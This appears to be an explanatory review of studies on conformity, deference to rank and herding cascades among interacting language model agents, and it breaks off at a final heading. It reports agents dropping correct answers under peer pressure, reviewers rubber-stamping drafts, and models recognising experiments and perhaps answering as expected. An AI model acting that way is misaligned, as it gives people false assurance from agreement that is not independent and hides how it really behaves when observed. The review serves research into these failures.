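# Social Bias and Status Among Interacting Language Model Agents

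## Agents, groups and the human experiments behind this research

Social bias among language model agents is the tendency to be influenced by how many peers agree, what rank they hold or which group they belong to, more than the peers' accuracy justifies. Developers increasingly run such agents in teams, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. The bias therefore affects how much assurance people gain when several AI systems agree, or when one approves another's work. Researchers borrow most of their experimental designs from social psychology, which has studied the same tendencies in people for some seventy years.

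### What an agent knows about its peers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. On its own it only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. The model outputs a request for an action, such as running code or searching a file, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the program reaches a stopping condition. The record of earlier steps stays in the input and serves as short-term memory. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Several agents that interact in a shared environment make up a multi-agent system. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) lists specialized roles and communication in ordinary language among the features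 of such systems.

All of an agent's information about its peers is text in that input. In the system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation, the developer may tell the agent that it is a reviewer and that one of its four colleagues leads the team. Incoming messages usually carry a name or a header. Earlier messages show how the peers answered and who agreed with whom. The agent usually cannot check any of this, and the experiments in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) depend on that. The researchers insert a fictitious record in which peers endorsed a certain speaker, then test whether the model follows that speaker more, and whether it also follows a different speaker whose only link to the first is a shirt of the same color.

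A single line saying who wrote a message can shift a model's behavior considerably, because the model computes each next word from the whole input, including that line. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this effect in three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. They took moments in a debate when an agent had answered X and a peer had answered Y, and recorded the margin log p(Y) − log p(X), where p is the probability the model gives each answer. Then they swapped the labels, so that the peer's text was labeled as the agent's own previous opinion and the agent's text as the peer's, without changing the wording of either. The margin moved toward the text labeled as the agent's own by 0.75, 1.09 and 1.30 in the three models, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. Moving the same text to another place in the prompt shifted the margin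 by about 0.03 at most.

One line in a prompt can also change the outcome for a whole group. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies of simulated societies, reran a fake news simulation whose prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias. With that instruction, 56% of the agents came to believe the news, compared with 33% without it.

### How developers arrange agents

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise. In a common form, used by Batra and colleagues, three copies of one model first answer separately. In each later round, every copy receives the question, its own last response and the other two responses. The majority answer after the final round is the group's answer. Other versions add a critic or a judge, often with very short instructions. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop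 Reasoning* (2026), the judge receives two candidate answers and is told to select the better one, or the closer one if both are wrong. A developer who labels each answer with the name of whoever wrote it introduces a status cue, perhaps without meaning to.

In a review chain, one agent writes a draft and another accepts it or sends it back with comments. This repeats until the reviewer accepts the draft or the loop hits its limit. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, lists this among the most widely deployed patterns. The guide also warns that a reviewer with no criteria beyond "check whether this is good" will rubber-stamp the draft. With no group involved, the social risk is in how the reviewer treats a particular author.

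In a manager-subagent design, a lead agent splits up the task, assigns the parts to subagents and assembles the results. Anthropic recommends this design as the starting point for most uses, and its programming tool, Claude Code, works this way. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) cites studies of deployed systems on one framework platform, where the most common designs were this one and a simpler one in which a router sends each request to a suitable worker. Rank is part of the structure, since a subagent sees mainly what the manager passes down, and one subagent's findings reach another only through the manager, losing details along the way.

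On an open message board, nobody is in charge, and agents read from a shared space, act on what they find and write back. Moltbook, a social network whose participants are AI agents, is a public example. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents there post in topic communities, vote one another's posts up or down, comment on them and follow one another. Every post therefore has a visible author and a running tally of approval. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site over 40 days. Despite this volume, they found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and they concluded that the social layer "largely fails to emerge."

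In these settings, an agent may follow the majority (conformity), follow those of higher rank (deference), or follow or favor its own group (in-group favoritism).

### Bias and justified trust

None of the three is a fault in itself. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and an agent that is right 70% of the time disagrees with a peer that is right 90% of the time. The odds in favor of the peer's answer are (0.9 × 0.3) to (0.1 × 0.7), or nearly 4 to 1, so the agent should switch. If the peer is right only 70% of the time but has the title of director, the odds are even, and the title is no reason to switch. Influence becomes bias when it exceeds what the peer's accuracy warrants.

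The number of peers who disagree with an agent also matters, but so does whether they reached their answers independently. Suppose seven peers, each right 60% of the time, all contradict an agent that is right 70% of the time. If they answered independently, the probability that they are correct is about 88%. If they are copies of one model that fail on the same questions, their agreement counts as only one opinion, the probability drops to 39%, and the agent should keep its answer. Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence. When the correctness of three agents has correlation ρ, their votes are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent votes. When the agents had initially disagreed on a question, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, so counting them as three would overcount almost threefold. Three agents that reconsidered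 alone for twelve rounds were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters.

Researchers test for bias by holding the evidence fixed and varying a cue that has no bearing on accuracy. In the label swap described above, all the debaters were copies of the same model, so authorship was no guide to who was more likely to be right, yet it affected the answer. Another method compares the effects of a sign of competence and a sign of rank. Batra and colleagues introduced a peer either as a tenured professor in the field or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The record shifted the margin by 0.56, 0.88 and 1.91 in the three models, and the title shifted it by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79. A professor with a poor record carried less weight than a peer with no description. That ordering is sensible, although the title still substantially influenced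 one model, Google's Gemma.

Much of the literature tests models only with peers that give wrong answers. These tests can't distinguish a model that ignores everyone from one that can tell good answers from bad, because both would get a perfect score. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) criticizes earlier work for this and scores its models with both correct and incorrect peers.

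### Asch, Tajfel and Berger

In the early 1950s Solomon Asch seated one real participant among a group of people who were secretly working for him. Each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length, a task that people on their own almost never get wrong. On most trials Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn came. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, report that participants went along with the helpers about 32% of the time, and that a single helper who gave the correct answer cut the rate to about 5.5%. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people take the majority's answer as evidence about what is right, from normative conformity, in which they want the group's acceptance. Normative conformity was possible in Asch's experiment because the others in the room could judge the participant.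 Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, suggest that a language model can behave as if acceptance mattered to it because its training text records people who cared about acceptance.

Around 1970, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tested how little it takes to make people favor a group. They had schoolboys in Bristol estimate numbers of dots, or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They told each boy that his estimates or his taste placed him in one of two groups, but they actually assigned the groups at random. The boys then divided small sums of money between other boys, whom they knew only by a code number and a group. They did not know who else was in their own group and could gain nothing for themselves. They gave more to their own group, and often accepted a smaller total for it to widen its lead over the other. Psychologists call such a group minimal.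 Soffer and colleagues create one for a language model by adding a sentence to the system prompt that assigns the model to Group Blue and mentions a Group Green. A color carries no information about accuracy, so any effect it has on which answers the model accepts is bias.

Expectation states theory, developed by Joseph Berger and his colleagues, concerns how rank emerges in small groups of equals working on a common task. Some members soon speak more and influence the others more, and these differences follow gender, race or occupation even when those are irrelevant to the task. Berger's explanation is that members form expectations of how well each person will perform. Those expected to perform better get more chances to speak and a more favorable reception, which seems to confirm the expectation. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) describes the 1972 experiment that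 tested this idea. Pairs of enlisted Air Force men sat in separate booths, each believing that his partner held a different rank. They judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white area, which was so ambiguous that their choices were close to chance. Each man chose, saw his partner's choice and chose again, after being told that taking advice was legitimate and necessary. The researchers counted how often he kept his first choice when the two disagreed, and the theory predicted that men who thought they were outranked would keep it less often.

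Deference to higher military rank was a sign of bias in Berger's experiments because rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles. In Barkett's adaptation, status is relevant to the task. The models rate the sentiment of film reviews, and the high-status model has credentials in sentiment analysis, so deferring to it may be reasonable.

### Scripted peers and live peers

Experiments on agents come in two kinds. In a scripted-peer experiment, one real model reacts to peer answers written by the researchers. Soffer and colleagues, for example, show a model a question with one correct answer and responses from seven supposed participants who all choose the same wrong option. Without group labels, twelve models dropped their own judgment for the majority's in 13.3% of trials on average. Because only the researchers' text changes between conditions, researchers can trace a difference in answers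 to a single label. They can also make the majority wrong whenever they like and add group identities with one more sentence, whereas Abrams and colleagues needed a new experiment to add group identities with people.

In a live-interaction experiment all the agents are real models. Barkett's is about as small as these get. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, each rate a review from 0 to 1, see each other's credentials and rating, and may then revise. When one copy's prompt made it "senior expert and team leader" and the other's made it "junior trainee", the junior moved toward its partner in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. With equal standing the rates were 44% and 42%. (The results table counts about 500 pairs for each condition, the methods chapter 50.)

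Anagnou and Salge point out that the scripted "confederates" in such tests are lines of text, so the model cannot influence its peers, and the test cannot show whether a group would settle on a shared answer or split. The test may not even measure a response to peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer between a model's first and second attempts at a question. Six models of up to 9 billion parameters abandoned 79.4% of their initially correct answers when the lines were attributed to a panel of expert professors, 66.5% when the same assertion had no speaker, and 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Most of the apparent conformity in these fairly small models was therefore a reaction to repeated text. The remainder is not all bias either, because deferring to six professors is reasonable for a model that treats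 the prompt as accurate, and when the panel was right, the models corrected 78.4% of their initially wrong answers.

Models may also recognize the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from published simulations and asked them to infer the purpose. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% for studies of conformity. The same researchers also took a test that showed a model only a tally of other agents' choices and changed it into a round-table discussion. The model then changed its answer less often, and in some configurations the herding vanished. The researchers treat the original effect as an artifact. That may well be right for human crowds, but agents on a message board do read bare tallies, so the original result is still informative about them.

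Live experiments can reveal group behavior that researchers could not predict from any single agent. In a naming game that Anagnou and Salge discuss, 24 agents meet in random pairs and earn points for choosing the same name from a list of ten. The population converges on one name, and it tends toward certain names even though individual agents show no such preference. Researchers can find out how much chance affects the outcome by running many groups from the same starting point, as the Music Lab experiment did with human listeners. However, live experiments give researchers less control. The experimenters set the payoffs, so the game does not show which conventions agents would form unprompted, and an agent that revises its answer in a live exchange might have done so anyway on a second look.

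Batra and colleagues deal with that last problem by rerunning every debate without the peers' messages, and by editing messages from real debates to see which part had the effect. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's answer alone moved the margin by 0.59, while the peer's reasoning without the final answer moved it by 1.31.

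## When an agent drops its own answer for the majority's

Most experiments on conformity ask an agent the same question twice. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) first have a model answer a multiple-choice question alone and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They then show it one-line answers, without reasons, from six invented peers with ordinary first names, and ask the question again. The model's first answer stays in the conversation, and the model can keep or change it.

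The conformity rate is the share of trials in which an agent moves to the answer most peers gave, counting only trials in which it started with a different one. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) use a looser measure in *Herd Behavior*, the flip rate, which counts every change of answer, whatever the new answer is. But agents often change answers without any majority to follow. When all six peers in Qu and colleagues' study said they were unsure, the four models still changed 25.3% of their answers, and two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, changed 44%. It therefore helps to know which answer the agent moves to. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* reports that agents' new answers concentrate on the option the peers named instead of spreading across the others, which would not happen if the agents were merely wavering.

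The harmful rate is the share of an agent's initially right answers that it changes to wrong ones, and the helpful rate is the share of its initially wrong answers that it changes to right ones. An agent that always gives in to a unanimous group scores 100% on both, and one that never changes its answer scores zero on both. A good agent has a low harmful rate and a high helpful rate.

### When giving way is right

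Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and three peers, each right 70% of the time, all give the other answer. The odds start at 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, in favor of the agent's answer. If that answer is right, a peer who disagrees has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If it is wrong, the peer is right, which happens 70% of the time. Each independent disagreement therefore multiplies the odds by 3/7, and after three of them the odds are

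4 × (3/7)³ ≈ 0.31

which is a probability of about 24%. The agent should yield.

Now suppose the three peers are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, so their answers count as one. The vote is still three to one against the agent, but its odds of being right change only once, to 4 × 3/7 ≈ 1.71. That is a probability of about 63%, so the agent should keep its answer.

Two independent peers would be enough to change the agent's mind, since they would bring it down to 42%, but one would not.

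Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more options, because independent peers are less likely to pick the same wrong one by chance. With four options, three independent peers who agree on a different answer would cut the agent's confidence in its own from 80% to about 3%, while three copies of one peer would cut it to about 57%. These figures assume that the agent's remaining doubt is spread evenly over the other three options, and that a peer's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones.

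The prompts in these experiments generally omit how accurate the peers are and whether they share an origin. A model that takes six names to be six separate people of fair ability should usually defer to them, so a high conformity rate doesn't by itself prove bias. Treating one source repeated six times as six sources would be a clearer fault, and Hu and Qu found something close to that. They varied how many lines in the prompt asserted a wrong answer. One line with no speaker moved their models in 91.6% of cases, and one line with a named speaker did so in 51.3%. Six lines moved them in 74.7% of cases when the same assertion was repeated without a speaker, and in 62.7% when the lines came from six different speakers. The models did respond to additional speakers, as they should, but assertions without a named speaker had more effect with both one line and six.

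### Confidence and format

Cho and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and measured its confidence by the probability it gave each option. They could then vary how likely the model had rated the peer's answer. The model switched 48% of the time when the peer named its second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer named the option it had rated least likely. It switched most often when it gave its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one.

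Cho and colleagues call that second probability the model's perceived confidence in its peer. But the prompt doesn't indicate how confident the peer is, and they actually measured how plausible the model found the answer before it saw any peer. The finding is therefore mostly a point in the model's favor, since an agent that is 60% confident in its own answer should switch more readily than one that is 90% confident. Following the tempting peer did lower accuracy on factual questions, as expected, because that peer was designed to always give the model's second choice.

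Moral questions show a similar pattern. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) placed an agent in a four-agent deliberation and varied how many of the others supported or opposed it. Views far from the agent's own influenced it less than closer ones did. The models fell into two groups by capability, and in one group each additional opponent lowered the agent's confidence by about the same amount, with no tipping point.

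The way the prompt presents the votes also affects how often the model switches. Cho and colleagues compared five formats: a count, a percentage, a list of names under each answer, one line per peer, and one line per peer with a reason. On factual questions, the first four gave flip rates of 21% or 22%, and adding reasons raised the rate to 30%. Reasons also made the model less sensitive to the balance of votes. The correlation between switching and the balance in the model's favor was −0.37 with percentages and −0.07 with reasons. The model also switched more when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first, which is bias even by a strict standard, since the order of a list has no bearing on who is right.

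In groups of five, the instructions "Please be agreeable" and "Please be stubborn" both left the flip rate on factual questions at 55%, the same as with no instruction. Changing how the peers were presented had more effect. When the peers gave reasons, were described as having graduate degrees, and appeared with the disagreeing ones first, the flip rate rose to 63%. The groups then reached a unanimous right answer on 29% of questions, compared with 18% in the baseline. Cho and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated herding can help a group. A simpler explanation is that the peers' explanations supplied some reasoning that the baseline mostly lacked. Agents that reasoned step by step without peers reached 23%.

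### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu and colleagues measured how often four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones, using 2,500 questions. When their peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. That share rose by 47 points, to 62.9%, when six peers agreed on a wrong answer. Six peers agreeing on the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected by 19 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

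| Model | Right answers dropped, split peers | Right answers dropped, all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed, split peers | Wrong answers fixed, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

The true gap is probably smaller than 47 against 19, because the split condition used as the baseline already favored the right answer. Three peers gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This baseline reduces harmful changes and encourages helpful ones, so the harmful rate has more room to rise. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed a unanimous group nearly every time, whether the group was right or wrong, yet measured from this baseline it looks twice as easy to mislead as to correct. Qu and colleagues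 also point out that the questions a model gets wrong at first are likely to be harder, and that seeing only a peer's answer letter may not help much with those.

Still, the other three models gave up right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones, even if one ignores the baseline. A model whose confidence tracks its accuracy should do the opposite, because it would be less sure of its wrong answers and therefore easier to sway from them.

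When peers unanimously give the same wrong answer, agents that were already wrong also tend to switch to it. Of the initially wrong answers, 56.8% changed to the peers' answer, compared with 20.7% when the peers were split. These switches don't change accuracy, but they make scattered mistakes look like a consensus.

A model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether it has conformed. Hu and Qu measured output probabilities and found that models switched decisively, with the wrong option's probability rising under pressure by 0.79 from a starting value of 0.06. Qu and colleagues instead asked models to rate their own confidence. Models that had changed their answer when facing a unanimous group reported slightly less confidence than those that had changed it when facing a split group.

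Prompting models to think more made them less likely to change their answers, for better or worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the harmful rate under unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also fixed fewer of their own mistakes. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier reasoning, which remains in the conversation, anchors it to its first answer. A prompt to reconsider after the second answer mainly made models return to their first one. It lowered the harmful rate to 41.2%, but also lowered the helpful rate under unanimous correct peers from 52.7% to 33.4%.

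### Isolation in live debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied the same step among real models. They ran two-round debates in various groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Agents dropped a right answer most often when nobody else in the group shared it, and less often as more peers did. This resembles Asch's finding about a single ally but is only a correlation. An agent that is alone with the right answer is probably facing a hard question, and it may have been unsure before it read the others' answers.

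Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On a test of everyday knowledge, every combination of models did worse after debating than it would have done by voting on the first answers, though some lost less than a point. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the results were more mixed. A group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%, while a group with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Wynn and colleagues also tried promising the agents a payoff for correct answers, because paying survey respondents for accuracy reduces partisan bias. The promise did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, which in many cases became more frequent.

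In Batra and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of debate were about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote on the first answers in two models, and not reliably more accurate in the third. Debate also led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone did. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A person who treats disagreement as a warning sign would therefore get fewer warnings after a debate, with very little gain in accuracy. In a large population, agents adopting the majority's answer one after another can produce a cascade.

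### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

In a debate, an agent usually sees its last answer labeled as its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *When Identity Skews Debate* that this label distorts the outcome. They measure the distortion in cases where an agent and its peer have just disagreed. They define conformity as the probability that the agent next gives the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the probability that it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because the agent may choose a third option.

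Their model assigns the agent some amount of belief in each option, and each answer it reads adds weight to the option named. Let a_peer and a_self be its prior belief in the two answers, w_peer and w_self the weights it adds for them, and A the total over all options. The probability of giving an answer is that answer's share of A, so

conformity − obstinacy = [(a_peer − a_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / A

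The difference in a reflects how the agent judges the two answers, while the difference in w reflects only who gave them. Without labels, the agent cannot tell who gave which answer, so the difference in w should disappear. If all the agents are copies of one model, the difference in a should also average out to zero, because an agent is equally likely to be on either side of a disagreement.

Choi and colleagues remove the labels that show an agent which answer is its own and which is its peer's, and present both as the opinions of unnamed agents. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical exam questions. Removing the labels lowered the share of disagreements in which it took the peer's answer from 80.0% to 51.2%, and raised the share in which it kept its own from 19.2% to 48.8%. The rate at which it gave up a right answer for the peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which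 it accepted a correction fell by only 14.9%. Across five models and four tests, hiding the labels reduced the bias toward the peer in 18 of 20 combinations. It did not always bring the bias close to zero, though. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from favoring its peer to favoring itself by about as much.

These results are hard to reconcile with Batra and colleagues' label swap, in which a text had more influence when the prompt presented it as the agent's own. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, but it favored its peers' answers in Choi and colleagues' experiment and its own in Batra and colleagues'. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. Choi and colleagues' labeled prompt contains the agent's own opinion, then the other agents' opinions, and then an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" in an updated response, which reads like a request to use what the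 others said. In the anonymous version, the same instruction covers the agent's own answer as well. Batra and colleagues kept the wording fixed and swapped only the texts. They also recorded the agent's answer immediately, while Choi and colleagues recorded it after the agent had written out its reasoning.

There is fairly good evidence that removing the labels from this kind of prompt reduces conformity, but the reason is much less clear. Hiding all information about authors would also remove group labels, which separately affect conformity, but it would discard any record of which peers tend to be correct.

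### Inside the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In most models, each layer uses attention, which lets the computation at one word draw on earlier words, and this is how a peer's message reaches the agent's answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, traced peer pressure to a range of middle layers where attention causally affects the outcome, according to a summary by Batra and colleagues. They also found that a single correct dissenter can sharply reduce how often a model gives in.

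Batra and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention to the disagreeing peers' messages in every layer where they could. This removed 132% of the messages' effect in Llama-3.1-8B and 117% in Gemma-4-E4B, meaning the block moved these models further from the peers' answer than replacing the messages with neutral filler did. In Qwen3.5-9B it removed only 80%. Three quarters of that model's layers have no standard attention to block. They carry earlier text forward in a compressed running state, which is presumably how the rest of the influence gets through. A tool that traced peer influence through attention alone would miss about a fifth of it in this model.

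The same team also investigated when an agent changes its mind. They forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answer in the ordinary run, 65.4% in Qwen, 52.4% in Llama and 48.5% in Gemma already gave the new answer at this point. Among agents that changed their answer while reconsidering alone, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. So in roughly half or more of the switches made after reading peers' messages, the agent had the new answer before it wrote its explanation. The explanation in the transcript may therefore have played no part in the change.

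### How far the PIMMUR objection reaches

The bare-tally test that *The PIMMUR Principles* rebuilt as a round-table discussion was Cho and colleagues' experiment. In the new version, GPT-4o-mini talked for four turns with peers whom the researchers had told which answer to favor, and it had to work out from the conversation what the others thought. The researchers report that the design of the experiment predicted switching with an odds ratio of 1.54, over 2,152 questions. That is a modest difference. If half the agents switched in the original design, about 39% would switch in the discussion. (The regression formula they print contains no term for the design, so it is unclear how they obtained the ratio.)

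The rerun also gave the agent weaker evidence. An agent that has to infer its peers' views from conversation has less information than one that reads an exact count, so it should switch answers less often. Peers who argue for an assigned answer may also argue badly. The lower rate therefore shows that the effect depends on how the votes reach the agent, as Cho and colleagues' comparison of formats had already suggested. It does not show that the original effect was spurious.

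The audit is mainly about simulations of human society. Its discussion exempts studies of whether "a given machine collective exhibits a particular behavior," although its introduction places the spontaneous emergence of human social behavior in language models within scope. Research on how AI agents treat one another's answers is exempt as long as nobody uses it to draw conclusions about people.

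Models that recognize the experiment are a problem under either reading. A model that identifies an Asch experiment may give the expected response or deliberately resist the majority, and a developer could not infer from either how it behaves in real use. Recognition also seems to be becoming more common. In the researchers' pilot review of 39 papers, earlier models identified the purpose of the simulation 50.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for recent models in the full audit, though the two reviews covered different sets of studies.

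The live debates are better evidence of conformity because nobody told the peers what to answer. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of Batra and colleagues' initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone. Some of that convergence is surely fair persuasion, but unanimous errors also increased. The strength of the effect in the systems companies now deploy remains uncertain, since most of these measurements come from GPT-4o-mini and from models of 7 to 10 billion parameters answering questions with fixed options.

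## How copying spreads through a population of agents

When an agent copies its peers, later agents may copy it in turn. Suppose many agents choose between two options, one after another, and each sees how many earlier agents chose each option. A small early lead for one option sways a few agents who would otherwise have chosen the other. Their choices enlarge the lead, which then sways more agents. The lead can grow much more among a thousand agents reading the same tally than among three agents in a debate.

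### How two wrong choices start a cascade

Two papers by economists described this process in 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In a simple version of the model, options A and B are equally likely to be right. Each agent receives a private signal that points to the right option 70% of the time, independently of the other agents' signals. The agents choose in order, see all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and pick whichever option is more likely to be right. When the evidence is tied, they follow their own signal.

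The first agent has only its signal, so its choice reveals that signal. The second agent's choice also reveals its signal, because it follows that signal whether it agrees with the first choice or ties the evidence. If both choose B, the third agent can infer two signals for B. Even if its own signal points to A, the odds in favor of B are (7/3)² × (3/7) = 7/3, or a probability of 70%, so it chooses B. It would choose B with either signal, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, as is every later agent, so nothing in the model can end the cascade.

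If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. From an even score, the next two choices are therefore both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and split otherwise. The share of sequences that end in a wrong cascade is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

Every agent here reasons correctly and gains by copying, since a cascade is right 84.5% of the time and a single signal only 70%. But copying makes a large group less accurate than it would be if its agents voted independently. A thousand agents in a cascade are about as reliable as a majority vote among five independent agents, which would be right 83.7% of the time. A vote among 21 independent agents would be right about 97% of the time.

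Language models don't necessarily weigh evidence this way. They may give a tally more or less weight than it deserves, so researchers have to measure how cascades among models behave.

### The Music Lab experiment with language models

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab study, in which people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, they ran nine separate copies of the site, or "worlds", in parallel. Eight showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the ninth did not. Showing the counts made the songs' success more unequal. It also made success harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another.

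Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, rebuilt the experiment for 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs to reduce the risk that a model would know them from training, and showed the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four of the 48 titles, read the lyrics of those songs, and said whether it would recommend each one. Good lyrics therefore couldn't help a song whose title no agent picked. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

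For each model, the researchers ran 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents saw no counts. Eight weak-influence worlds had 720 agents each, who saw the counts beside titles in random order. Eight strong-influence worlds, also with 720 agents each, showed the counts with the most recommended songs at the top. This came to 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

If song i receives r_w(i) of the R_w recommendations in world w, its market share is

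p_w(i) = r_w(i) / R_w

The shares in the world without counts show what the model prefers when its agents choose independently. The divergence of another world from those shares is

D_w = Σ p_w(i) × log[p_w(i) / p_ind(i)]

summed over the 48 songs, after adding 0.5 to every count so that no share is zero. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.) A song that rises from 2% of recommendations to 20% adds 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46. Songs that lose share subtract from the total, which is zero only when the two sets of shares match.

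Unpredictability compares the eight worlds of one condition with each other. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in market share over all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaged over songs:

u(i) = (1/28) Σ |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|

U = (1/48) Σ u(i)

If the counts led agents in every world to favor the same few songs, divergence would be high and unpredictability low. High unpredictability means the outcome depends on what the first few agents happened to choose.

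Showing the counts changed the outcome in all 13 models. Divergence averaged about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that answer directly diverged further than reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The ratio was 2.4 under weak influence and 3.2 under strong influence. Unpredictability was close to zero without the counts. With them, models that answer directly were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and under strong influence GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people.

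The researchers also compared two predictors of a song's popularity, its share in the world without counts and its share among the first 30 agents in its own world.

| Population | Weak influence: independent choice | Weak influence: first 30 agents | Strong influence: independent choice | Strong influence: first 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
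| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The numbers are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the first 30 agents under strong influence almost completely determined the final ranking, which had little to do with the model's preferences without that influence. GPT-5's correlations are high instead because its early agents and its independent agents liked much the same songs, so both groups predicted the final ranking.

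A cascade in the classic model never corrects itself, but a real one can if agents still give some weight to their own judgment. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and correlated the ranking of songs in each half with the ranking in the world without counts. A higher correlation in the later half means that the group is returning to its independent preferences. The correlation rose in 15 of 16 human worlds, and the average rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the models, changes went in both directions and averaged about zero under strong influence. A population that stays near its independent choices throughout, as GPT-5's did, has little to correct, so the absence of a rise is not always a failure.

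The comparison with people is loose, and the researchers treat it as qualitative. People heard the songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, while agents read lyrics, sampled exactly four and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people saw a grid instead of a list. People also favored songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, which most of the models hardly did. Position therefore probably caused some of the human herding under strong influence, and the true gap between people and models may be larger than the measured one. Settling this would require a human experiment with the same lyrics and task.

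Comparisons among the models are more reliable, because they all did the same task. Divergence fell as scores on a general capability index rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Newer models may therefore herd less on this task. Letting agents open 12 songs instead of four also reduced herding, presumably because their choice of titles mattered less.

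### The critical strength of copying

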